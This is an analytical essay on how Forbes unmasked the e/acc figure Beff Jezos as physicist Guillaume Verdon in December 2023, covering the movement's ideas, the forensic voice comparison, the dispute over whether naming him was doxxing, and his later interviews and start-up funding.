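# Forbes's identification of Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, December 2023

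## The anonymous account and how Forbes identified its owner

On 1 December 2023, Forbes reported that Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist and former Google quantum computing researcher, ran the pseudonymous Twitter account @BasedBeffJezos. Under that name he had co-founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc (pronounced "ee-ack"), a movement that advocates faster technological progress, above all in AI, and opposes regulating it.

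The pseudonym is a play on the name of Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon. Later that month, Mollman (2023) wrote in Fortune, in *Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk are shaping our future in outer space*, that few people had known who used it. Verdon's company, Extropic, was a stealth start-up, one that keeps its product, and often its founders, out of public view.

### What effective accelerationism held

In May 2022 four pseudonymous authors, @BasedBeffJezos, @bayeslord, @zestular and @creatine_cycle, published a newsletter introducing effective accelerationism. Beff Jezos announced it on Twitter the same month. According to Nadia Asparouhova's essay *Tech Strikes Back* (The New Atlantis, 2024), he later admitted that the announcement was a bit of a "shitpost", a deliberately unserious provocation. The name is a mocking play on effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to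 try to do the most good. Part of that movement works on the risk of extinction from AI. The name also borrows from accelerationism, an older line of thought, shaped mainly by the philosopher Nick Land, about letting capitalism and technology speed up until they transform society.

Verdon described these beginnings in a 2026 interview on Manifold, physicist Steve Hsu's podcast. He had met his co-authors in Twitter Spaces, the platform's live audio rooms, and after one long session they wrote notes that became the first post. The Spaces also let the public hear Verdon's voice. The early ones were mostly Beff Jezos and Bayeslord talking to each other, with fewer than ten people listening. By December 2023 they drew up to 10,000, The Free Press reported.

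In July 2022 Beff Jezos and Bayeslord published a fuller statement, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which followers treat as the manifesto. It starts from the physicist Jeremy England's theory of dissipative adaptation, which holds that matter in a flow of energy tends to rearrange itself into forms that capture and use up more of that energy. Beff Jezos and Bayeslord conclude from this that the universe exponentially favours futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy available to do work) and turns it into entropy. They see life, evolution and intelligence as instances of this process, along with companies and states, which they call "meta-organisms". They also regard capitalism as a form of intelligence, because it moves resources towards the meta-organisms that are useful to civilisation.

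Beff Jezos and Bayeslord base their case against regulation on Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, which relates the rate at which a population's average fitness changes to the variance in fitness within it. They apply this to whole societies, arguing that variety among firms and technologies lets a civilisation adapt and that heavy regulation suppresses this variety. They add that regulators rely on simple models of a chaotic system they can only partly observe, and that central control would fail even if regulators could observe all of it. In their view, the free market should find uses for new technologies.

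The argument depends on the premise that whatever the universe makes probable is worth helping along, which physics does not supply. The post refers to following the "will of the universe". In a reply beneath it, a reader described a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the nutrients in her body could serve younger living things, and asked whether anyone would find that persuasive. There is also some tension between telling readers that they cannot stop the acceleration, as the post's closing summary does, and campaigning against people who might slow it.

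The most contested tenet concerns human beings. The authors profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life" and expect consciousness to move onto non-biological hardware in order to spread beyond Earth. In *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* (2023), Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who takes the risk of extinction from AI seriously, read this as acceptance of human extinction. Commenters on that post objected that Jezos expected markets to keep AI well behaved and cared a lot about consciousness surviving. Mowshowitz also pointed to surveys in which perhaps 15% of those willing to use the e/acc label endorsed the position he attributed to its founder. Most people who adopted the label seem to have meant only that they were enthusiastic about building things and impatient with "doomers" and "decels", the movement's derogatory names for people who fear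 catastrophe from AI or want to slow it down. Bayeslord insisted that e/acc valued work on making AI reliable, according to The New Atlantis.

By September 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, the head of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, had put "e/acc" in their Twitter profiles, according to The Irish Times' *Tech titans push for their utopia but at what cost* (2023). Asparouhova also lists co-founders of the software companies Notion and Intercom among the interested figures. When Andreessen published a "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" that October, Gizmodo described the anonymous Beff Jezos as key to the movement behind it. Roose's column, *The Automation Race* (2023), opens with an accelerationist party in November, when hundreds of people packed a San Francisco nightclub with the musician Grimes as DJ.

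On 17 November, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within a week. Andreessen posted "E/acc!" that Saturday, and Fortune (2023) presented the crisis as a struggle between accelerationists and doomers. Émile Torres, in Truthdig's *'Effective Accelerationism' and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* (2023), wrote that the media framed it in a similar way, with effective altruists as the opposing side. Molly White, in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* (2023), wrote that the phrase entered the mainstream during the same events. The Forbes article came out two weeks after the firing, when many readers had only just heard of the movement.

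### Verdon's two identities

Verdon had a conventional scientific career under his own name. He studied mathematics and physics at McGill University in Montreal and did graduate work at the University of Waterloo's Institute for Quantum Computing. His field was quantum machine learning, which tries to run learning algorithms on quantum computers, and he was a key contributor to TensorFlow Quantum, Google's software for it. He also worked at X (formerly Google X), Alphabet's laboratory for speculative projects. In 2022 he co-founded Extropic with Trevor McCourt to build thermodynamic AI hardware, which uses the random fluctuations of physical systems to compute. He said he had left big tech, moved back in with his parents, sold his car and spent about $100,000 on graphics processors.

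Verdon posted memes and provocations as Beff Jezos, and by late 2023 the account had just reached 50,000 followers. He has given several reasons for starting it anonymously. On 29 December 2023, in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, he said that having to answer for everything he posted had narrowed what he said and, in turn, what he thought. He also wanted people to judge his ideas without reference to his job or record.

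In the later Manifold interview, Verdon added a more practical motive. He was working on secret projects at Google X, felt watched, and chose the name so that people would guess he worked at Amazon. He also called Beff Jezos an "instrumental character". Because Twitter's algorithm rewarded both agreement and outrage, he took the position furthest from the prevailing worry about AI to create an opposite pole. This doesn't contradict the explanation he gave Fridman in 2023, which was about free thought, but it adds hiding from an employer and a deliberate strategy to get attention.

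Verdon told Fridman that nothing public had connected his company, Extropic, with his legal name. Forbes therefore had to connect Verdon to Extropic as well as to Beff Jezos, and it succeeded in doing both.

### The reporting, step by step

The fullest account of the reporting comes from Verdon, who knew it only as its subject. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that it began with "a first reporter on the Thursday", who did not yet have all the information. He gave no date. Forbes published the article on a Friday, so he may have meant the day before, which would make the last stage very quick, but he could also have meant a Thursday in an earlier week.

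He said the journalists then compared notes across the organisation and "sensor fused" them, a robotics term for combining readings from several sensors. By then, he said, they had "way too much". He did not explain how he knew what happened inside Forbes.

He also named as sources his private Facebook account and filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. He did not say how reporters could see the Facebook account or which filings they used. Private companies that raise money from investors commonly file a short public notice with the SEC naming their officers, so such a notice would be a natural way to connect Extropic to Verdon.

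The journalists also contacted his investors, which was what frightened him. He told Fridman that a start-up founder has no bosses except investors, and his were now messaging him to say that Forbes had worked out everything and to ask what he would do. He decided to get ahead of the story for the company's sake and acknowledged being Beff Jezos because, he said, "they had me cornered".

Verdon is the only source for the first contact, the pooled notes, the filings, the Facebook account and the approach to investors. Other parts of the sequence come from Mike Solana, who runs the technology publication Pirate Wires and attacked Forbes the day after the article appeared (Solana, in *Thot Police* (2023)). Based on emails he had obtained by the reporter, Emily Baker-White, he reported that she had gone ahead after a conversation with her editors. He also reported that her colleague Alex Konrad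 had contributed, which fits Verdon's account of several journalists holding different pieces. Solana wrote that Verdon had given Forbes an interview under "extreme emotional duress". His wording is polemical, but the byline, the contributor and the interview are facts that Forbes could easily have denied.

Forbes published Baker-White's article on the Friday night. According to Solana's hostile summary, it presented Beff Jezos as the provocative leader of a movement sweeping Silicon Valley and described his ideas as extreme. It also traced one of his favourite ideas, that believing in a future helps to bring it about, to Nick Land, and mentioned Land's embrace of racism. Baker-White quoted a Stanford professor, a scholar of accelerationism at the University of Chichester and an unnamed venture capitalist.

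Solana argued that if Verdon had refused to talk, Forbes would have had little more than an unverified name. This argument is hard to accept because his piece leaves out the voice comparison.

### The voice comparison

Verdon had been recorded giving scientific talks under his own name and speaking for hours in Twitter Spaces as Beff Jezos. According to later summaries of the Forbes article, the National Center for Media Forensics at the University of Colorado Denver analysed the voices and found that they matched. When Fridman described the method as a comparison of past talks with Spaces, Verdon agreed.

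The centre had done this kind of work before. In 2019 CEDAR Audio, whose equipment the centre used to clean the sound, described how the centre's director, Catalin Grigoras, and his team had helped confirm the identity of a man who claimed to be the narrator of terrorist propaganda videos. They compared the soundtrack of an execution video with samples from various suspects.

Forensic voice comparison means analyzing recordings to judge how likely it is that the same person speaks in them. Grigoras and Smith (2013) write in *Automatic Speaker Recognition, Voice Biometrics, and Forensic Speaker Comparison* that automatic systems assess the similarities between two voices "given a population of speakers". The population matters because any two men of similar age and accent will sound somewhat alike. A typical system cuts each recording into very short slices, measures how the sound energy in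 each slice is spread across frequencies, and condenses the results into a list of numbers that represents the voice. It then scores how similar the two lists are. To interpret the score, the analyst compares it with scores from pairs of recordings known to come from the same speaker or from different speakers.

The result, in the framework that many researchers now favour, is a likelihood ratio: the probability of finding this much similarity if one person made both recordings, divided by the probability of finding it if two different people did. The ratio measures the strength of the voice evidence. It does not give the probability that Verdon was Beff Jezos, which also depends on what else the reporters knew:

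odds after the comparison = likelihood ratio × odds before it

Suppose, for illustration, that the ratio were one million. If the reporters had no other clue and the speaker could have been any of 100 million men, the comparison would raise the odds that he was Verdon from about one in 100 million to about one in a hundred. If other evidence had already made the odds even, the same ratio would raise them to a million to one. Morrison and Enzinger (2019), in *Introduction to Forensic Voice Comparison*, describe other ways of stating a conclusion, including a flat verdict of identification, exclusion or "inconclusive", which is easier to print but doesn't show how much of the certainty came from the voice.

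A voice comparison system that performs well on clean recordings can do worse on a mismatched pair, such as a Twitter Space, where the sound is compressed, and a conference talk, recorded with a different microphone in a different room. Analysts therefore need to test the system under conditions like those of the case. Grigoras and Smith acknowledged in 2013 that forensic voice comparison had no internationally accepted standard procedure, and researchers have since reached a consensus on how to validate such systems. Even a perfect comparison would identify only the person who spoke in a Space, not the person who typed the posts. Verdon's own admission established that he wrote them.

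Accounts differ on whether voice analysis produced the identification or confirmed one that Forbes had already made. Mowshowitz wrote that Forbes identified Beff Jezos "using voice matching software", which suggests that the software found him. Fridman suggested to Verdon that the match came "primarily" from the voice analysis. Verdon repeated "the match" and immediately brought up the filings and the Facebook account, which reads as a partial correction. In the later summaries of the article, the voice analysis supports an identification that Forbes had reached by other means.

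The last version is the most plausible. Somebody had to think of Verdon and collect his talks before comparing his voice with that of Beff Jezos, just as the Denver team in the earlier case worked from samples of known suspects. No account describes a search through a large library of voices, which could in principle have produced his name without a prior suspect. More likely, the filings and other biographical details made Verdon a strong suspect, and the voice comparison then made Forbes willing to name him.

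### The ground Forbes gave

Forbes justified naming Verdon by citing the public interest, the principle that journalists may publish private facts when the public has good reason to know them. Verdon said the journalists used the phrase with him before publication, and that this was what alarmed him. Solana found the same phrase in Baker-White's emails about the decision she had made with her editors. Verdon linked it to having just passed 50,000 followers, but that may be his own inference. According to Solana's summary, the article gives more weight to the account's leading role in a movement that Andreessen and Tan had publicly endorsed. Within hours, people were disputing whether that was reason enough to publish his name.

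## The dispute over whether it was doxxing or journalism

Critics accused Forbes of "doxxing" Verdon, which means publishing identifying information about someone against their will. People arguing on Twitter conflated whether publishing only a name counts as doxxing with whether Forbes had a good enough reason to publish Verdon's. The questions are separate because a reporter could have a good reason to doxx someone.

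### Whether a name alone is doxxing

Forbes expected to be accused of doxxing. According to readers who quoted the article, it said in a parenthesis that naming the person behind an account of public note is not doxxing. It defined doxxing as a kind of online harassment, often gendered, in which someone maliciously publishes private details such as an address or phone number. Mowshowitz replied that people who doxx someone should at least admit it.

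Most published definitions are broader. Douglas (2016), in *Doxing*, quotes an Oxford dictionary entry that covers "private or identifying information", typically published with malicious intent. Anderson and Wood (2021), in *Doxxing*, likewise write that the intent is "usually" malicious. Amarasingam and Galloway (2024), in *Where Are They Now*, contrast this with Anne Cheung's argument that some doxxers sincerely believe they are exposing a threat to society. The words "typically" and "usually" allow for doxxing without malice, and a legal name is plainly identifying information. According to Molas's literature review, *Doxing* (2025), scholars still argue about the concept, its ethics and its legality.

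The most useful definition for this case is from Douglas, a philosopher then at the University of Twente, who describes doxxing as publicly releasing one kind of knowledge about a person's identity in a way that creates a verifiable link to another kind. These kinds include a legal name, a pseudonym, a location and a pattern of habits. By that definition Forbes doxxed Verdon, because it linked his pseudonym to his legal name and gave evidence for the link.

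Douglas also sorts doxxing by what the person loses:

- Deanonymizing doxxing removes anonymity, for example by revealing who is behind a pseudonym.
- Targeting doxxing removes obscurity by revealing where someone can be physically found.
- Delegitimizing doxxing attacks credibility by releasing private information meant to shame or discredit.

The Forbes article is a clear case of deanonymizing doxxing. Solana would have had every reason to complain if Forbes had published a home address, but did not accuse it of doing so. Baker-White criticised ideas that Verdon had published himself, which was ordinary criticism and not the release of private information.

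Forbes's own definition is close to what Douglas calls targeting doxxing, with malice added. One difference is that Douglas classes revealing a phone number as deanonymizing, because it connects a number to a name without showing where the person is. He also points out that one form of doxxing makes the others easier. Anyone who has a name can search public records for an address, so a publication that prints only the name cannot be sure that others won't look for the address.

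The broad definition has a drawback too, because it covers a lot of ordinary reporting. *Thinking Outside the Dox* (2022), a paper on press law, discusses reporters who used public records to question whether Eric Adams, then a leading candidate for mayor of New York, lived where he said he did. Most people would call that investigative journalism, but some privacy advocates might call it doxxing.

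Officials can also use the word "doxxing" to avoid questions. In January 2026, an immigration agent killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. Gizmodo's *How the Definition of Doxxing Is Being Twisted* recounts how the Department of Homeland Security refused the next day to confirm the agent's name, saying this would be doxxing, even though a local newspaper had already reported it.

Twitter has also changed what it forbids. In December 2022 it suspended ten journalists in a dispute over an account that tracked Elon Musk's private jet. The complaint was about sharing location. In March 2024, after users circulated a name for the anonymous far-right cartoonist StoneToss, Twitter extended its rules on private information to cover the identity of anonymous users. This came more than three months after the Forbes article, and Twitter's rules don't apply to what a magazine publishes on its own site. But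 the change suggests that the earlier rules did not clearly prohibit posting an anonymous user's name alone.

Forbes doxxed Verdon in the usual sense of the word, but this doesn't show that it acted wrongly. Anderson and Wood include public interest among their seven motives for doxxing, along with others such as extortion and retribution. Forbes could have accepted the label and still defended publishing his name.

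### The case for naming him

The dispute was mainly about ethics. Identifying an anonymous speaker is almost never illegal in the United States, according to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, which discusses when it is wrong.

Forbes's stated justification was that Beff Jezos's influence was growing, and there is a reasonable case for this. His movement's supporters included people who decide which start-ups get money. The New Atlantis also names Jim O'Neill, a science investor and former government official, as a supporter. After the OpenAI crisis, it was also natural for readers to ask who was speaking for accelerationism.

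A stronger argument for naming Verdon is that he had a conflict of interest. He was campaigning against AI regulation under a pseudonym while running an AI hardware start-up that stood to gain from rapid, lightly regulated growth in AI. Forbes reported on the company, but according to accounts of its article, it justified naming him by his influence rather than by this conflict.

Douglas describes how drug companies have designed and run studies, then published them under the names of seemingly independent researchers. He thinks exposure is in the public interest when ghostwriting hides the real author's interests. People who took Beff Jezos for a disinterested enthusiast were also unaware of the author's interests. The parallel is limited because doctors use medical studies to choose treatments, and because readers of an obvious pseudonym at least know that the writer's identity is hidden.

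The Washington Post defended a similar decision in 2022, when it named Chaya Raichik as the person behind Libs of TikTok, a Twitter account that reposted videos by left-wing users for ridicule. In a statement reproduced in Mediaite's *Washington Post Defends Taylor Lorenz in Statement*, the Post's Cameron Barr argued that Raichik had significantly affected public discourse and that her identity was already public knowledge on social media. Barr added that the paper had published no details of her personal life. Forbes could also argue that Verdon had affected public discourse, but not that his name was already widely known.

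Douglas sets a stricter test. He puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to reveal the name, and requires that the matter affect the public's welfare, not just satisfy its curiosity. He mostly has wrongdoing or deception in mind, and thinks a publisher should reveal only what is needed to establish it. In a later chapter, *Doxing as Audience Vigilantism against Hate Speech*, he defends exposing people who practise hate speech, but still thinks that not all personal information may be released.

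In his 2016 paper, Douglas applied the test to Newsweek's attempt to identify Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous creator of Bitcoin. He saw little public benefit in identifying him, because anyone could examine Bitcoin's theory and code without knowing who wrote them. Readers could likewise judge the e/acc manifesto's arguments without knowing who wrote it, but they had no way to examine Verdon's financial interest.

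Forbes could have disclosed that interest without naming him, by reporting that the founder of a stealth AI hardware company ran the account. That would have given readers most of what they needed to judge him, but they would have had to take Forbes's word for it, Verdon could have denied it, and others might well have worked out his name from the description. Forbes therefore had a good reason to reveal the company and a weaker one to reveal the name. An allegation of wrongdoing would have made the case for naming him much stronger, but no account of the article includes one.

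Publications that often deal with pseudonymous people tend to require a stronger reason for identifying them. In its newsroom standards, the cryptocurrency news outlet CoinDesk (2020) called outing someone against their will "a rare exception" for cases where the public has a compelling interest in knowing, and ruled out mere "human interest" as a reason. Later in the statement, it asks for an "overwhelming" public interest. Verdon's influence and his undisclosed business could plausibly meet the "compelling" standard, but it is hard to see how they met the "overwhelming" one.

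### Solana's case against Forbes

Solana thought the argument over definitions was a distraction that journalists used to avoid the moral question of whether people have a right to speak anonymously in public. In defence of anonymity, he cited the American founders, who argued with each other in print under pseudonyms, and then people who had recently suffered for dissenting on subjects such as public health, crime and gender. He acknowledged that real names would solve the problem of bots and foreign agents and might make social media more pleasant, but thought powerful people would gain most.

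Douglas's paper supports part of this. It includes the sociologist Gary Marx's list of reasons for anonymity, such as avoiding persecution and getting readers to focus on the message instead of the messenger. Verdon himself gave a version of the second reason. These reasons support requiring a justification before naming someone, but they don't show that naming someone is never justified. Solana's case against the Forbes article depends on further claims.

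Solana wrote that Verdon had "so little influence or power", citing an early-stage start-up and 50,000 followers. The figures are right but leave out who the followers were. Solana also argued that the article's real targets were Andreessen and Tan, which makes sense only if e/acc mattered to powerful people, and he assured anonymous technologists that they had "tycoons of industry" as allies. He insisted that e/acc was just a funny meme, not a movement. Mowshowitz answered that memes do not write manifestos or put badges of loyalty in their bios. Still, although Verdon had powerful admirers, he held no office, and his influence was over what people thought and posted.

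Solana also claimed that Forbes published the story to warn anonymous posters that it would expose them too if they sided with men like Andreessen and Tan. His evidence doesn't support this. The emails he obtained show a reporter and her editors deciding that the story was in the public interest, as one would expect if they sincerely believed that it was. He also inferred from the editors' involvement that doxxing was a policy of the Forbes technology team, but one approved story isn't enough to establish a policy.

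An article can frighten people even if its author didn't intend it to. Douglas worries that if publishers may expose anyone whose views they consider harmful to the public, exposure becomes a way of intimidating people with unpopular opinions. An anonymous poster with a following like Verdon's could reasonably have concluded that a magazine might expose them next. There is little direct evidence of this effect. Amarasingam and Galloway cite a study by Franz and Thatcher of 14 doxxing victims, which found that they became more cautious about the opinions they shared. But that study covered people who had been exposed, while Solana was concerned about onlookers.

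Solana's remaining charge was that Baker-White had implied that Verdon was close to white supremacy, based on the passage that mentions Nick Land's racism. Baker-White does not attribute Land's views to Verdon there, and the intellectual debt to Land is real. But a hurried reader could easily have associated Verdon with racism, which Solana says none of Verdon's posts would support. The complaint about insinuation is fair, though Solana overstated it when he wrote that she had implied Verdon was a white nationalist. It also has limited bearing on the decision to name Verdon, except that the association does him more harm now that his investors and colleagues know who he is.

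### Condemnation from e/acc's opponents

Some of the strongest criticism of Forbes came from people who thought e/acc was badly wrong. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger sympathetic to effective altruism, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 305* that he disagreed with Jezos on the issues but that doxxing wasn't acceptable. He admitted he had no great way to fight back, but he blocked Baker-White on Twitter, said he would avoid linking to Forbes on his blog for at least a year, and promised never to give an interview to any Forbes journalist. He also asked readers what else he could do.

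Alexander had taken down his earlier blog, Slate Star Codex, in June 2020 because a New York Times reporter planned to print his full name, which he kept off the blog. He disclosed the name himself when he started Astral Codex Ten in January 2021, and the Times printed it the following month. Some people had excused the Times because he had already revealed his name elsewhere. Alexander argued that this excuse did not apply to Forbes, which had "caught Jezos by applying voice recognition software to his podcast appearances".

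The contrast is less sharp than he made it. The voice comparison probably confirmed an identification that Forbes had reached from other clues, some of which Verdon had left himself, although he had never publicly put his name to the account. The comparison with Alexander favours Forbes in one respect, because Verdon's name linked the account to a company with a stake in the subject he was posting about, whereas Alexander's surname would have told readers little they needed to judge his essays. Alexander also feared that publishing his surname would damage his work with patients.

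Mowshowitz was just as firm in telling people not to doxx anyone, even someone whose policies they thought likely to kill everyone on Earth, which was roughly his view of Verdon's policies. He saw nothing wrong with building a reputation under a pseudonym. But he disagreed with Solana about the rest of the article, and thought Baker-White had described Verdon's views fairly.

Alexander and Mowshowitz took this position even though both would have benefited if the exposure had damaged e/acc. But they were not neutral about pseudonyms, since many people in their circle write under one and Alexander's quarrel with the Times was still fresh.

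Mowshowitz also wrote that he had yet to see anyone defend the decision. But Solana had reported on 2 December that Alex Konrad, who contributed to the article, was defending it on Twitter. Solana also complained that Baker-White had reshared a post in which another journalist argued that Verdon was complicit in his own unmasking. Mowshowitz's remark is good evidence that opinion was one-sided among the people he read, who mostly argued about technology and AI. Konrad was defending his own work, so his defence is weak evidence of what other journalists thought.

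Outside those circles the reaction was milder. Fortune used both terms, writing that Forbes had published an article "identifying (or 'doxing')" Verdon. Tech Won't Save Us, a podcast critical of the technology industry, listed the Forbes story without criticism as background reading in the notes to its episode *How Effective Accelerationism Divides Silicon Valley*. Even Upstream, a podcast that invited Verdon to tell his side a week later, used the neutral "identity revealed" in its description of the episode, though it used "doxxing" in the title, *Beff Jezos on doxxing, e/acc, and why crypto will save AI* (2023).

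### The Community Notes

Community Notes, a system in which Twitter users write notes on posts and rate one another's notes, preserves some of the argument as it happened. A note becomes public only after enough raters of differing views find it helpful. Twitter does not choose which notes appear, and a simple majority of votes is not enough, as Bellingcat's *X's Community Notes is Spreading False Information About Taylor Swift's Bodyguard* (2023) explains. A proposed note therefore shows only what its writer thought unless it was displayed, which is a sign of wider agreement.

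By the morning of 2 December, users were rating a note that accused Forbes of doxxing, which its author defined as publishing personally identifiable information online without consent. The author linked to Wikipedia and two security companies, and added that people broadly consider doxxing unethical and "in some cases criminal". One user rated the note helpful and another somewhat helpful, according to Birdwatch Archive (2023), a website that stores the notes.

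Someone submitted the same text again just after midnight GMT on 3 December. About four and a half hours later, this copy had the status "needs more ratings", the only status Birdwatch Archive records for it. Nothing in the archived records shows that Twitter ever displayed either copy.

Another user wrote a counter-note beginning "NNN", shorthand for "no note needed". This user agreed that doxxing is bad and that Forbes had "clearly done it", but argued that nothing in Forbes's tweet was misleading and that the complaint belonged in a reply. One rater found the counter-note helpful, and an hour later another did not. Its argument was a good one, because Community Notes exists to correct misleading posts and people were using it to register a moral objection. Whoever wrote the resubmitted doxxing note had ticked the boxes for missing context and "other", but not the one for factual error.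 Still, even the user who opposed the note never questioned whether publishing a name was doxxing.

In a separate note, someone objected to a post implying that Beff Jezos had agreed to an interview before Forbes knew who he was, and wrote that Forbes had gone to "great lengths" to doxx him without his consent. A user rated the note helpful on 4 December, but the archived rating doesn't show the note's final status or who wrote the post. The post may have been the one about Verdon's complicity that annoyed Solana, or one like it.

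Verdon's account of being cornered supports the note on the order of events, though he and Forbes may have been in contact before Forbes was certain of his identity. If he agreed to talk because Forbes already had his name, giving the interview did not mean he consented to Forbes publishing his name.

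## What Verdon said and did after he was named

After the Forbes article appeared, Verdon confirmed on Twitter that he was Beff Jezos, declared victory and started promoting Extropic. He soon posted a picture on Twitter, and within days he showed his face in a video interview, according to *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023) in Turing Church, a newsletter sympathetic to the movement.

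Verdon also intended to go on promoting e/acc as Beff Jezos, although some people within the movement had criticised him, according to Best of AI's *Who is @BasedBeffJezos, the leader of the tech elite's e/acc movement*, an automated summary of the Forbes article. In *Malware*, an issue of the Boys Club newsletter, Deana reported that he had admitted to Forbes that the account was over the top. He did it partly as a joke, because "it's what gets algorithmically amplified", but he was serious about speeding up AI.

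### Extropic's announcement

On 4 December, three days after the article, Extropic (2023) announced a $14.1 million seed round (a start-up's first large investment from outsiders). Steve Jang's firm, Kindred Ventures, led the round, and at least seven other funds joined it. The company also named 15 individual investors, including Aidan Gomez of the AI company Cohere, Aravind Srinivas of the AI search company Perplexity, Tobias Lütke of Shopify, and Garry Tan.

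By December at the latest, Tan had invested in Extropic, the company run by Verdon, who founded the movement Tan endorsed in his Twitter profile. Readers could not have seen that connection from the profile while Beff Jezos was anonymous and Extropic was in stealth.

In the announcement, Extropic named its leaders as Verdon, Trevor McCourt and Christopher Chamberland, a quantum computer architect who had worked at Microsoft, IBM and Amazon. Verdon's biography does not mention Beff Jezos, but his followers would have recognised the style. The text opens as a "transmission from the future" and presents the funding as a milestone in "wielding the techno-capital machine". BetaKit's *Canadian-led AI hardware startup Extropic secures over $14 million* called the post "cryptic" and noted that it offered few technical details.

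The investors had almost certainly committed their money before Forbes published. Best of AI's summary already includes the $14.1 million figure, and it would be hard to sign up eight funds and more than a dozen individuals over a weekend. But Forbes may have affected the timing of the announcement. Verdon said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that, in trying to get ahead of Forbes, he "ended up disclosing" the company's existence and some of its leadership. Nouns News' *Who Is Beff Jezos*, an automated and error-ridden summary of another podcast from that month, also has him explaining that he had to rush announcements once people could connect him with the company.

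Extropic's next steps were consistent with a hurried start. On 12 December Extropic (2023) issued a second, more conventional press release about the same round, which is why some accounts give the later date. In March 2024 it published a technical outline and announced a prototype superconducting processor. Both TechPowerUp (2024) and Tom's Hardware's *AI startup Extropic emerges from stealth with superconducting processors* described the company as coming out of stealth only then. In December it could tell the public about its team and funding but not much about its technology. Verdon would presumably have announced the funding eventually, but Forbes made him do it sooner.

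### The interviews

Verdon first told his side to friendly audiences. On 8 December he appeared on Erik Torenberg's podcast, Upstream, with a panel that included Bayeslord, his still-anonymous co-founder. They spent about a quarter of an hour on how Forbes had found him and why journalists should get to decide who stays anonymous. They spent the remaining hour or more on the movement, cryptocurrency, the 2024 elections and Extropic's hardware.

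According to the Nouns News summary, which seems to cover the same conversation, Verdon talked about founding a research institution and paying open-source programmers. He worried that a few companies with a government-backed monopoly would control what language models may output. He also described e/acc as a thin framework that people could copy and modify, as programmers do with shared code. Turing Church reported a similar remark and pointed to an existing variant, "d/acc", proposed by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum.

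The Fridman interview came out on 29 December, but Verdon spoke in it of the OpenAI crisis as "a couple of weeks ago", so they probably recorded it early in the month. Fridman had interviewed the real Jeff Bezos just before, and enjoyed the joke. He also questioned Verdon on policy more closely than the other hosts seem to have done, reading out four proposals from a group of researchers that included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of deep learning:

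- AI laboratories should give independent auditors access.
- Companies and governments should spend a third of their AI research funding on safety.
- Companies should have to adopt safety measures if they find dangerous capabilities in their models.
- Companies should be liable for harms they could have foreseen and prevented.

Verdon was less opposed to these than his posts might suggest. He thought that whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for what it does, and he expected auditing firms to appear because customers would want proof of reliability. He rejected the one-third figure as arbitrary and did not directly answer the point about dangerous capabilities. He mainly objected to large AI companies and governments growing too close, and he called for a "separation of AI and state". When Fridman asked for the probability that AI would kill most people, Verdon declined to give one,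 arguing that the future is too chaotic for anyone to estimate it.

Joe Lonsdale, a venture capitalist and co-founder of the data company Palantir, was more admiring in his half-hour conversation with Verdon, *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*. He introduced e/acc as an antidote to dystopian science fiction and called it an important movement. The two discussed the arguments against it and whether it is compatible with religion. This gave Verdon a way to present e/acc to people who might be put off by its talk of post-human intelligence.

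The name Beff Jezos was also more newsworthy than before. On 30 December, the day after the Fridman interview, Mollman used it in a Fortune headline about Musk's and Jeff Bezos's plans for space, alongside the opinion that the billionaires had "earned the right" to shape the future there.

Verdon complained that Forbes had cornered him, but within a month he had announced his funding and was promoting his ideas to much larger audiences. Forbes had permanently taken away his choice over whether people would know who he was, but he could still choose how to respond. If he had stayed silent, Forbes's portrait would have been the only one available. As a founder who needed engineers and capital, he would have been foolish to waste the attention, however much he resented how it came.

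Verdon's later success doesn't show that he consented to being named, and the article may not have harmed him on balance even though he didn't consent. His account calls for some caution, because the story of a founder hunted by the press suited a movement that saw itself as a rebellion, and he told it on programmes where he also described his company's chips. But Solana also reported that Verdon was under duress.

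### His argument for anonymity

Verdon made his fullest case to Fridman. His first premise, which was also behind the account, was that ideas should be judged separately from their author's record. He compared starting an anonymous account to replaying a video game from the beginning with the skills gained the first time. Building a large following from nothing showed him that his ideas could spread without his reputation.

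Events after the article partly support him. Turing Church mentioned his impressive scientific credentials when explaining why it agreed with him, so people did start to weigh his ideas by his status, in this case in his favour. But his argument works best for ideas that readers can check themselves. Most of his readers could not check a claim about what physics implies for civilisation, so an author's training is relevant to whether they should believe it.

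Verdon also argued that fear of consequences narrows thought as well as speech. He told Fridman that when he began posting anonymously, it felt as if he had "unclamped some variables" in his brain. Fridman found this interesting but pointed out that fear doesn't have to limit thought, because people can think things they never say. Verdon's evidence is his own experience, which is plausible and hard to test. He kept posting provocatively after Forbes named him, so exposure did not visibly restrain him. Someone with an ordinary employer and no wealthy backers might react differently.

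The third premise is that opponents can put pressure on a person once they know his name. Verdon believed that AI executives cared what his community thought of their decisions. He and his allies had accused large AI companies of using fear of catastrophe to get rules that would keep out competitors. Now, he said, "they know where to apply pressure to silence me". The worry is reasonable, but he gave Fridman no example of an AI company trying to silence him. The only pressure he described came from Forbes's reporting and from investors alarmed by it.

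He concluded from these premises that if journalists expose everyone who reaches a certain following, exposure becomes a way of suppressing speech. His view of AI safety also depends on open speech. He expects markets to favour reliable AI, and when Fridman objected that markets suffer from manipulation and poor information, Verdon answered that this was why people needed freedom of speech and thought. If anonymity helps people criticise powerful companies, it helps customers choose well, and in his theory those choices make AI safe.

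The same reasoning counts against hiding a commercial interest such as Verdon's. He told Fridman that AI depends on too few hardware suppliers, naming Nvidia, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, and ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips. He then offered his own company's work as another option. His argument may be right, but he stands to gain if people accept it.

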